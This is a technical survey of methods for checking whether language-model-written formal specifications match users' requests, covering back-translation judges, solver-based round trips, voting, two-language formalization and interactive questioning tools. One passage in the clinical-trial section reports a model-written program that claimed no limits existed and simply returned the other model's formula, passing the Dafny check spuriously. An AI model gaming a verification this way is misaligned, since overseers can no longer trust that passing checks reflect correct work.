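The two direct judges differed as well. Yu and colleagues gave theirs four criteria and told it to compare the parts of the problem step by step, whereas the one in the claimcheck study could answer only yes or no. This probably isn't the full explanation, because when Amster and colleagues removed the translation step but let the judge fill in its usual report, it still did worse than the yes-or-no judge with the list. Exam problems can also be long and complicated, and the errors in the Mathesis sample were a model's own. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unclear.

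LeanScorer, the best method in the Mathesis comparison, checks a Lean statement without translating it back into plain language. A model first splits the request into its conditions and conclusions. A second call then rates how well the Lean statement expresses each one, and one serious mismatch brings the total score to zero. This approach can miss errors when a statement has all the right parts in the wrong places. Yu and colleagues found that LeanScorer sometimes accepted statements that listed the conditions but had only "true" as the conclusion. In another example, from a different translation model, the task was to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, but the Lean version listed that fact among its assumptions.

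### Matching clause by clause

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, combined back-translation with a check of the separate parts. Their tool, Monty, turns English descriptions of Java methods into assertions that can run as part of a test:

1. A model writes five candidate assertions.
2. For each candidate, a model translates the assertion back into English.
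3. A judge checks whether every clause of the request has a match in the translation and the other way round. It gives a score from -1 for a contradiction to 1 for a full match.
4. Monty averages eight such scores and discards candidates below 0.6.

It also compiles the candidates and runs them on generated inputs. If the best candidate that holds in those runs differs from the best one that fails, it asks the user about an example where the two give different results.

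One request was that after an insertion at a valid position in a list, the value at that position is the inserted element. One candidate covered only positions before the end of the list, so it left out insertion at the very end. Its translation stated this limit, and its score fell to 0.525, below the cut-off. Another candidate got a perfect score even though it crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing value. In its translation, one element "equals" the other, which is also how a person would describe the version that doesn't crash. Running the assertion exposed the problem.

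On the main set of 416 descriptions, the first answer from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, was right 75 percent of the time. With the same model, 91.6 percent of the answers Monty returned were right. The number of right answers rose only from 312 to 315, so precision improved mainly because Monty returned nothing for about 70 descriptions. This is still useful to someone who would rather have no specification than a wrong one. On a subset of 96 descriptions, the strongest models improved less, from 88.5 to 95.6 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6 to 92.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

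These figures include the effect of running the candidates. To isolate the judge's effect, Liu and colleagues measured how well each kind of score separated correct candidates from incorrect ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.622 |
| Plain back-translation | 0.610 |
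| Clause by clause, without the method's documentation | 0.618 |
| Clause by clause, with the documentation | 0.659 |

The direct judge, which also had the documentation, did slightly better than plain back-translation. This agrees more with Mathesis than with claimcheck. Liu and colleagues say their first version of the check, which asked whether each English text implied the other, was too sensitive to differences in phrasing. A judge with that fault would reject many good specifications, as the back-translation method in Mathesis did. The clause-by-clause check had the best overall result, but on a small set of methods with deliberately broken code it scored 0.510, hardly better than guessing, while the direct judge scored 0.571.

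### The full round trip

In all these methods, a language model makes the final comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, gave that job to a solver:

1. A model turns the request into a formula.
2. A fresh call, which does not receive the request, translates the formula into English.
3. Another fresh call turns that English into a second formula.
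4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

They applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. All the formulas drew on a fixed vocabulary, with terms such as the speed of a vehicle at a given time, because a solver treats terms with different names as different even when they mean the same thing. The two formulas were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

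When the formulas differed, a model used the request, the translation and both formulas to identify the earliest faulty step. The system then redid that step and the ones after it. After at most three rounds, 79 to 86 percent of the rules passed. Diagnosis was GPT-5.2's weak point. It attributed the error to the first step of the process in 83 percent of rounds on traffic rules and 97 percent on wildlife rules. When Claude Opus 4.6 made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 91 percent of the traffic rules and 95 percent of the wildlife rules passed.

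Agreement between the formulas is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the request isn't used after the first step. If the second and third steps work perfectly, they reproduce the first formula along with any errors in it. GPT-4's postcondition for the shared-elements task would become something like "every element of the result is in both lists, and nothing repeats". A competent model would translate that back into the same postcondition, and the solver would report that the two are equivalent, even though neither requires the result to include *all* the shared elements, as the request did. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a condition that is missing from both formulas.

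Agreement could still be a useful sign if difficult rules tend to go wrong at several steps. To test this, the researchers used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed as when they were equivalent. But it also did so for about 16 percent of the rules with equivalent formulas, and some of these are probably false alarms because the model is unreliable on legal text.

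One of the researchers also read 25 rules and their formulas without knowing which had passed the solver's check. A detail was wrong in one of the 14 formulas that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed, and the rest were faithful. A gap at least this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Most of the failures in this sample were false alarms. The sample contained no seriously wrong formula, so it can't show whether the round trip would catch one.

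### Natural errors, long specifications and ambiguous requests

The highest scores come from planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Negated statements make up 92 percent of the mismatches in claimcheck's Isabelle items and 83 percent in Rocq, and Amster and colleagues call negation the easiest defect in their collection to catch. A model that misunderstands a request will rarely write its exact opposite. Monty tested judges on errors that models made while trying to write correct assertions, and no method had an overall AUC above 0.66. Monty also used a weaker model as the judge, so the kind of error can't account for the whole difference.

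The method is also untested on long specifications. Every item in the claimcheck collection is a single contract or theorem statement, short enough to take in at once. Amrollahi and colleagues formalized each rule by itself, although laws often rely on definitions and exceptions in other sections. An accurate translation of a specification with hundreds of clauses would be about as long as the specification, and the judge would have to notice if one clause was missing.

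When a request is ambiguous, the translation and the judge can both be right while the specification is wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of "x is positive", which usually means x > 0 but sometimes means x >= 0, so a judge could reasonably accept either formula. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every docstring is detailed enough to determine a single result for each input.

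The request to find the shared elements of two lists doesn't meet that condition. An accurate translation of the item-by-item formula would be "each value occurs in the result as often as it does in whichever list has fewer copies," and of the other formula, "each value found in both lists occurs in the result exactly once." A lenient judge should accept both, since both find the shared elements, and a strict one might reject both for adding a rule about repeats that the request doesn't mention. The judge doesn't know which rule this user wants. But a user who expects [2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] could choose the second translation without reading either formula.

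## Comparing specifications written independently

Instead of translating one specification back into English, a model can write several from the same request and a solver can compare them. If several attempts turn out to mean the same thing, that might be a sign that they are right. The usual way to use this is voting:

1. A model writes a specification from the request many times, starting afresh each time.
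2. For every two specifications, a solver tries to prove that they are equivalent.
3. Equivalent specifications go into the same group, however differently they are worded.
4. The user gets a specification from the largest group.

*Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) applies this to theorem statements. It treats two statements as equivalent when their premises are equivalent and so are their conclusions. It then groups equivalent statements and scores each one by its group's share of the total, so a statement in a group of 12 out of 30 scores 0.4. Statements that use different variables are hard to compare because the solver has no information about which variables correspond. Contracts for a single function mostly avoid this problem because the function's signature names the inputs.

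Voting relies on correct specifications all meaning the same thing and incorrect ones being wrong in different ways. The correct specifications then form one group, while the incorrect ones are split among many small groups.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose that two specifications each have a 60 percent chance of being right, that their errors are independent, and that a wrong specification is equally likely to have any of ten wrong meanings. Then:

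```
both right:                 0.6 × 0.6              = 0.36
both wrong in the same way: 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/10       = 0.016
right, if the two agree:    0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016)  = 96%
```

Agreement raises the chance of being right from 60 to 96 percent. It does much less if the errors have something in common:

| How the errors arise | Both right | Both wrong in the same way | Share of agreements that are right |
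|---|---|---|---|
| ten equally likely mistakes | 36% | 1.6% | 96% |
| only one likely mistake | 36% | 16% | 69% |
| one likely mistake, and some requests are harder | 45% | 25% | 64% |
| one likely mistake, always on the same requests | 60% | 40% | 60% |

In the last row the two specifications always agree, so agreement is no evidence at all.

For the third row, suppose that half of the requests are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30 percent chance, so the average is still 60 percent. The two writers never communicate, and their errors on any given request are independent. But both are wrong more often than before because they tend to fail on the same hard requests. On the hard requests, both are right 9 percent of the time and both make the mistake 49 percent of the time, so only 16 percent of their agreements are right.

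### How often writers make the same mistake

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical argument that programs written from one document can't be assumed to fail independently, because everyone is likely to misread the same parts in the same way. In a well-known 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

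Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They obtained 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, even though a much smaller circle can contain them when they are nearly in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

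Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs will outvote it. Voting can't correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs share it.

Using different models makes errors somewhat less alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F and G of T tests independently, they should share F × G / T failures on average, or 1.2 if each fails 6 of 30 tests. The real programs shared many more failures than this formula predicts. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, but 27 percent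 when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Voting on specifications usually takes all its samples from one model with one prompt, so those samples probably share many errors.

Different models are not fully independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but they measured whether two programs failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong answer.

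In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, although on 98.4 percent of questions at least one model was right. The best single model scored 90.5 percent, but someone without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

These studies concern programs and quiz answers, but Dai and colleagues measured the same thing for specifications. When a model wrote two wrong specifications for the same task, they had the same meaning about 25 percent of the time on HumanEval+ and 10 percent on LiveCodeBench. A model choosing at random among four equally likely mistakes would also repeat itself 25 percent of the time.

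### A vote that selects the wrong specification

Averages hide the tasks on which one mistake dominates. One is HumanEval/135, the exercise that asks for the last drop in a list (a position where the number is smaller than the one before it), or -1 if there is none. Among Qwen3.6-Flash's 30 specifications for it, the most common meaning and the right one were:

```
8 of 30:  r = -1
          or (r is a drop, and no later position is)

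5 of 30:  (r = -1, and there are no drops)
          or (r is a drop, and no later position is)
```

The winning specification allows -1 on every list. If a program searches from the end of the list but stops before it reaches position 1, it returns -1 for [6,0,1,2,3]. The specification accepts this, although the right answer is 1.

Taking more samples would make the wrong meaning more likely to outnumber the right one. If the model's true rates are 8 in 30 for the wrong meaning and 5 in 30 for the right one, the wrong meaning will appear more often about three times in four with 30 samples, and more than 99 times in 100 with 300.

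### Writing the specification in two languages

Dai and colleagues try to separate the errors by making the model write in two artificial languages, which they call contrapuntal, after the independent melodies in a piece of music. The method builds a new pair of languages for each task:

1. The model writes specifications of the request in SMT-LIB until there are ten usable ones, called seeds. Some or all of them may be wrong.
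2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments and turns each fragment into a word of a new language. It does this twice, cutting in different places, to get two languages.
3. The model formalizes the request ten times in each language.
4. The program replaces every word with the fragment it stands for, which turns the results back into SMT-LIB.
5. A solver compares the specifications from the first language with those from the second. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

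Take a seed that contains the condition "if r = -1, then there are no drops". The two languages could have these words:

| First language | Second language |
|---|---|
| "if r = -1, then ___" | "if ___, then ___" |
| "there are no drops" | "r = -1" |
| | "there are no drops" |

The condition takes two words in the first language and three in the second. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed but no seed has the same structure in both. If the structures matched, the model could repeat a formula by swapping one set of words for another, and comparing the languages would be no better than ordinary voting.

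The fragments can also help the model find the right answer. On HumanEval/135, wrong specifications contain the parts of the right one, and the model can recombine them. The specifications the method accepted for this exercise allow -1 only when there are no drops.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with voting and with the round trip, in which a model formalizes a back-translation again. Each method used 30 model responses per task. The table shows the share of accepted specifications that accepted every known right output and rejected wrong outputs from every mutant:

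| Tasks and model | No filter | Round trip | Voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 18.3% | 23.8% | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 34.9% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 41.8% | 70.6% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 8.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 19.5% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 55.6% |
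| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 28.1% | 41.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

Dai and colleagues report average relative gains over the best alternative of 12.0 percent (about 5 percentage points) on HumanEval+ and 42.9 percent (about 14 percentage points) on LiveCodeBench.

The method gets these results by rarely returning a specification. It accepted one for only 29.8 percent of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting returned one for 73.3 and 48.8 percent. But the seeds contained a correct specification for only 39 and 13 percent of tasks, so voting must often have returned a wrong one.

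Multiplying these shares by the average success rate per task gives a rough idea of what a user would get by taking one accepted specification at random. The figures are per 100 tasks, averaged over the three model settings:

| Method | HumanEval+: right | Wrong or unconfirmed | None | LiveCodeBench: right | Wrong or unconfirmed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 24 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 42 | 48 |
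| Voting | 24 | 49 | 27 | 10 | 39 | 51 |
| Two languages | 15 | 15 | 70 | 4 | 5 | 91 |

The two-language method finds fewer correct specifications than voting, but it also returns far fewer wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for someone who would act on a wrong specification without noticing. But about half of the specifications it returns are not confirmed as correct, so its results still need another check.

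It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the two specifications making different errors. When both were wrong, writing them in different languages lowered the chance that they had the same meaning. The drop was small on HumanEval+, from 25.2 to 21.9 percent, and larger on LiveCodeBench, from 10.1 to 5.7 percent.

Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which splits the seeds at random into two halves and builds one language from each. The share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15 percent, or by 34.5 percent when every task counted equally. Having two languages is therefore not enough, but the experiment doesn't show which requirement matters more, because the simpler version dropped two at once: that both languages can express every seed and that their structures differ. On HumanEval/135, one of the two languages in the simpler version produced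 no correct specification, so the correct ones in the other language had nothing to match.

The full method generates specifications in both languages from the same seeds, so they can share a mistake. Dai and colleagues examined 216 failures. In 39 percent, the method accepted a wrong specification, and for most of these tasks no seed was correct. In the other 61 percent, it missed a chance to accept a correct specification, for instance because the model misused the new language or the solver ran out of time. The method also used 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

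*FOL-Proof* (2026) obtains the second reading without the language model, so the model's habits can't influence it. A separate linguistic analysis of the sentence produces a set of possible formal readings, and a solver checks the model's formula against them. The tool gives no verdict if the analysis doesn't support a construction in the sentence or if the solver can't decide.

### Two models reading the same clinical trial

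Two writers can also lose their independence through the information they receive. Maji (2026) studied this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using documents that state who may take part in a clinical trial. One model wrote a Dafny formula for the numerical conditions, such as a minimum age. Another wrote a program to decide whether a patient qualifies, and Dafny tried to prove that the program always agrees with the formula.

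In the first version, both models received the same list of conditions extracted from the document. The proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the formulas passed a mutation test with no misses. These results are weak evidence that the formulas matched the documents, because both models would have copied any misreading in the list.

Maji then had each model extract the conditions for itself. The second model received the names and types of the first model's variables, but not the limits on them. The results for 96 documents, leaving out those where a model produced nothing usable, were:

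| Writes the formula | Writes the program | Agree | One missed something | Contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

One of the agreements in the third row was spurious. The program's comments stated that the document gave no numerical limits, and its code then returned the result of the first model's formula. Dafny accepted this because the formula was being compared with itself. Maji found the case by searching the programs for the formula's name, and excluding this case lowered the agreement rate from 14.3 to 13.2 percent. The search would miss a copy that didn't use the formula's name.

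The two middle rows use the same pair of models with the roles swapped. As the program writer, GPT-4.1 nano, the weaker model, found only 44 percent of the variables in the other model's formula, while GPT-4.1 mini found 76 percent. But the roles also came with different instructions. The formula writer had to read the text literally, while the program writer had to consider what the trial's designers intended and infer limits they had only implied. Swapping the models therefore also swapped their instructions, and Maji notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions.

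The check can also miss conditions that the first model overlooks. The program has inputs only for the variables that model found, so if the model overlooks the age limit, the program can't test age and the proof can still succeed. A weak formula writer may therefore make agreement easier by leaving conditions out.

The different instructions affect the other rows too. GPT-4.1 mini's 59.3 percent agreement with itself compares a literal reading with an interpretive one, so two samples from the same prompt might agree more often. Newer models might follow the two instructions more closely and end up further apart, so the newest pair's low score doesn't mean those models read the documents worst. Without an answer key, Maji couldn't tell which model was right when they disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

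Agreement was also rarer for longer formulas. GPT-4.1 mini's specifications matched each other on 79 percent of documents with one to three conditions, 53 percent of those with four to seven, and 2 of the 13 with eight or more. If each condition had an independent 89 percent chance of matching, the whole formula would match 79 percent of the time with two conditions and 56 percent with five. Most long specifications would then fail the comparison even though nearly all of their conditions matched, so comparing the conditions one by one makes more sense for these.

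Chance also affects the results. Maji ran the whole experiment three times, and the average agreement rates hardly changed. For the newest pair, though, only 51 percent of documents had the same outcome in all three runs.

### Finding an error or an ambiguity

When a solver proves that two specifications differ, at most one of them can be exactly what the user meant. This is true even if the writers were not independent, so disagreement is more dependable evidence than agreement. The solver can often give an input and output on which the two differ, and a tool can turn these into a question for the user.

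Some disagreements are plainly errors. For one trial in Maji's study, one model required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. For another trial, the models disagreed about whether someone aged exactly 18 could take part. A person can probably settle both by rereading the document.

Other disagreements arise because the request is ambiguous. The HumanEval exercise about rotations of a word, for example, leaves the answer for an empty word open. Thirteen ordinary samples gave "true" and two gave "false", so voting would have hidden the ambiguity. Eight of ten usable specifications in the first artificial language required "false", while all ten in the second required "true". The specifications within each language mostly agreed, and only the comparison between languages exposed the ambiguity. Dai and colleagues found this case while reading results by hand,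 so it doesn't show how often the method would reveal an ambiguity.

Independently written specifications can agree with each other and still not match what the user meant. If a model always interpreted "remove duplicates" the way GPT-4 did, all 30 samples would agree, but none would specify what the people who wrote that exercise wanted.

A user comparing guest lists and a user matching piles of coins can both type "find the shared elements of two lists". Any vote based on those words gives both users the same formula, which will be wrong for one of them however many samples or models the vote includes.

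## Asking the user questions that separate the candidates

The user with guest lists and the user with piles of coins would disagree about whether [2,2] is the right result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. This input and output form a distinguishing example, one on which two candidates differ. A user can judge it without reading a formula. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes TiCoder, a tool that finds these examples and asks the user about them. TiCoder chooses between programs, and later tools apply the same idea to specifications.

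### How TiCoder chooses a question

1. A language model writes many candidate programs from the request (100 in the experiments) and 50 tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. The tool runs the candidates on the test inputs and adds a test for every output they return. If any candidate gets an input right, the pool now contains a test with that right output.
3. For each test, the tool counts how many candidates pass and how many fail. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the candidates.
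4. It shows the user the top test and asks whether the output is right. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
5. After "yes", it discards the programs that fail the test. After "no", it discards the programs that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a fixed number of questions or runs out of tests. It then returns the tests the user approved and the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the other tests they pass.

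"Undefined" is for inputs that the function doesn't have to handle, such as -4 for a square root. The ranking in step 3 uses this score:

```
split score = min(passes, fails) / max(passes, fails)
```

A test scores 1 if it splits the candidates evenly and 0 if they all agree. Programs that crash on a test are not counted on either side.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the shared-elements request. Four return each shared value once, three match item by item, and one keeps every item in the first list that also occurs in the second.

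| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] give [2,3] | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2] | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| [1,2,2] and [2,3] give [2,2] | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |

TiCoder asks about the second test. The user in Lahiri's position paper answers no, which removes the four programs that return [2,2]. The other four all return each shared value once, so this one answer establishes that the user wants a set, where nothing repeats, rather than a multiset, where values can repeat. If the user had said yes, the third test would have separated the remaining two readings.

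A "yes" can also remove a good program. If one candidate returned [3,2] for the first test and the user approved [2,3], TiCoder would discard that candidate, even if the user didn't care about the order.

### How many questions it takes

Finding the right one of eight candidates takes three questions if each question splits the remaining candidates evenly, but can take seven if each question separates only one candidate from the rest.

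| How the questions split eight candidates | Fewest questions | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| in half each time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| two from the rest, while more than two remain | 2 | 3.25 | 4 |
| one from the rest | 1 | 4.4 | 7 |

The averages assume that each candidate is equally likely to be right. If every question splits the remaining n candidates evenly, finding the right one takes about log2(n) questions. In the worst case, each question rules out only one candidate, so it takes n - 1. For 100 candidates, that is about seven questions with even splits and 99 in the worst case. Candidates that behave identically count as one, which is why the eight programs above need at most two questions.

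Sometimes no yes-or-no question splits the candidates evenly. If eight programs return eight different outputs for an input, asking whether one of those outputs is right separates only one program from the other seven. Asking the user to type the right output would separate all eight at once. A second version of TiCoder does this, which takes more work from the user.

### Simulated users

Lahiri and colleagues first tested TiCoder without people, on 427 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and the 164 from HumanEval. Each exercise's reference program, which the tool couldn't see, stood in for the user. The answer was yes if the program returned the output in the test, no if it returned something else, and "undefined" if it crashed or never finished.

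The table shows how often the program that TiCoder ranked first was correct, with Codex writing the programs and tests:

| Questions asked | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48.2% | 30.5% |
| one | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| two | 76.3% | 68.9% |
| five | 85.9% | 84.5% |
| one, chosen at random | 63.2% | 48.4% |
| five, chosen at random | 71.9% | 57.8% |

The first question adds 22 points on MBPP and 25 on HumanEval. The second adds 6 and 14, and each of the next three adds about 3 and 5. The choice of question matters a great deal, because five random questions do only slightly better than one chosen by its split score.

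Part of the first gain comes from TiCoder's ranking of programs by the tests they pass, rather than from the user's answer. The figures for no questions are for a program picked at random from Codex's 100. CodeT, an earlier method that ranks programs in a similar way without asking anyone, reached 63.7 percent on MBPP and 58.5 percent on HumanEval. With one question, TiCoder scores 7 points higher than CodeT on MBPP and 3 points lower on HumanEval. With two questions, it scores higher on both.

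The simulation also assumes an ideal user who immediately gives the correct answer for every input, while a real user might first have to work out the hundredth prime number. The simulated user is stricter than some real users, because it rejects [5,4] whenever the reference program returns [4,5].

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, repeated the simulation with more models and described the results as an upper bound on what real users would achieve. A stronger model gets most of the benefit from a single question. With GPT-4-32k, the share of MBPP exercises solved rose from 67.1 to 81.6 percent after one question, and only to 83.7 percent after five. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 points within five questions, but the gains after five questions in its results table average only 33.5 points across all the models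 and both collections, even for the version where the user corrects wrong outputs.

### A study with 15 people

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a controlled study. They took three tasks from MBPP:

- decide whether a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore
- find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0
- find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list

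Each task came with five programs, four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one based on the reference solution. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which of the programs they saw, if any, was right. They could run the code but not edit it. Each person did one task with each of three assistants, and the researchers varied the pairing and the order. The first assistant showed all five programs straight away. The other two asked about two tests, then hid the programs that conflicted with the participant's answers.

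| What the assistant asked | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| whether each test was right | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| the right output for each test input | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

An attempt counted as correct only if the participant judged the tests correctly and picked the right program. With 15 attempts per assistant, 40 percent is six correct evaluations and 84 percent is twelve or thirteen. The difference between 40 and 84 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the difference between 40 and 64 percent could be, and so could the differences in time. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental load participants reported on a standard questionnaire.

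Some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer programs to read. Someone who answered the test questions correctly saw three or four programs instead of five, so a guess would succeed 25 to 33 percent of the time instead of 20. That increase is too small to explain the whole gain. The researchers also chose tasks and tests that suited the method, since at least one faulty program failed each test and the correct program was always among the five.

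Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. More importantly for specifications, the participants worked from a task description instead of their own requests. It told them what the program should do, and an interviewer answered questions about it. The study therefore shows that questions help people apply an intention they were given when they can also read and run the code.

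### From programs to specifications

A specification can allow several outputs for one input, so a question about specifications has to be about a pair of input and output. For two candidate specifications S1 and S2, a solver looks for a pair that one admits and the other rejects:

```
find x, y such that:  (S1(x, y) and not S2(x, y))  or  (S2(x, y) and not S1(x, y))
```

If the user accepts the pair, the tool discards the specifications that reject it, because they are too strong or mistaken. If the user rejects it, the tool discards those that admit it. A specification that admits both [4,5] and [5,4] survives when the user approves either, so this version doesn't penalize candidates for leaving the order open.

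Candidate specifications can also be too weak, which calls for questions that a set of programs might never raise. Take three postconditions for the shared-elements task and the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]:

| Proposed result | GPT-4's postcondition | Each shared value once | Item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,2] | rejects | rejects | admits |
| [2] | admits | admits | rejects |
| [] | admits | rejects | rejects |

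When the user rejects [2,2], the tool can discard the item-by-item formula but not GPT-4's postcondition, because that postcondition forbids repeats. To eliminate it, the tool has to ask about an obviously wrong result, such as the empty list. TiCoder builds its questions from model-written tests and program outputs, so it would propose the empty list only if a test happened to contain it or a faulty candidate happened to return it. A solver that compares the postconditions can find the empty list directly.

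Prasad, Austen and colleagues use this approach in PICK, a tool described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK works on text patterns, access-control policies and temporal logic. In all three, a program can compute where two candidates differ. Users rate concrete scenarios, and in the experiments this worked significantly better than showing them the candidate expressions.

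### Asking about events over time

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, such as "every request eventually gets a grant". A trace records what is true at each step in a sequence. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) cites recent studies that found that even experts make mistakes when they write fairly simple requirements in linear temporal logic, a common version of temporal logic.

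Consider the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." It has at least four readings:

```
A:  always (a ==> (b  or  next b))                b now or in the next step
B:  always (a ==> next next b)                    b exactly two steps later
C:  always (a ==> (next b  and  next next b))     b in both of the next two steps
D:  always (a ==> (next b  or  next next b))      b in at least one of the next two steps
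```

Now take a trace in which a holds only in step 1 and b only in step 2. Reading A allows it because b holds in the step after a. Reading D allows it too. Readings B and C forbid it, since both need b in step 3. If b instead holds only in step 3, readings B and D allow the trace and A and C forbid it. These two questions therefore separate all four readings:

| Where b holds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
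| step 2 only | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| step 3 only | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

The sentence comes from *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023). The expert who wrote it meant A, but the paper's tool, also called nl2spec, produced B. The tool shows the user which fragment of the formula each phrase became, with a confidence score based on how often repeated attempts agree, but doesn't ask about traces. Here the user can see that "b must hold in the next two steps" became "next next b", change it to "b or next b", and have the model translate the sentence again using the corrected fragment.

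Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a language model. At least nine were ambiguous. With Codex, nl2spec translated 16 correctly on the first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. The other five, including "Once a happened, b won't happen again," needed translation by hand.

In what Cosler and colleagues call a user study, the experts only supplied the sentences and intended formulas. The paper reports no trial in which outside users made the corrections. The 31 successes show that correcting fragments is enough if the person correcting them knows what the formula should be. A user who can't tell "next next b" from "b or next b" would need another kind of question.

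Two of the people who developed nl2spec also worked on ARTEMIS, which asks about traces. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Automating Requirements Formalization*:

1. A language model splits a requirement into parts and writes several versions of each part in a restricted form of English that has an exact meaning.
2. The user checks that the split hasn't lost or added anything.
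3. For each part, the tool looks for a trace that about half of the remaining versions allow. It leaves out variables that belong to other parts where it can, so that the trace is easier to judge.
4. The user accepts or rejects the trace, and the tool discards the versions that disagree. It repeats this until it can't separate the remaining versions.

One requirement is that an aircraft's autopilot "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when it exceeds sensor limits under certain conditions. The model produced nine versions of that phrase, including pulling up immediately, at the next step, and eventually. If the user accepts a trace with the pullup off in step 1 and on in step 2, that rules out "immediately", and if they then reject one where the pullup comes on only in step 3, that rules out "eventually". In the paper's example, three traces reduce the nine versions to one, whereas comparing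 versions in pairs could take eight comparisons.

Versions like these are easy to halve because some are stricter than others, so a trace can satisfy the lenient ones and violate the strict ones. Halving is impossible when no trace satisfies more than one version. If the user accepts a trace, that then settles which version they meant, but each trace they reject rules out at most one version.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for products such as a medical ventilator, robots and aircraft. They compared it with LTLTalk, an older tool that generates a trace to separate the two most likely candidates. LTLTalk needed up to 93 traces for a single requirement, while ARTEMIS needed at most 11. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer traces on average. The traces averaged about three steps and three variables, though the longest had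 19 steps.

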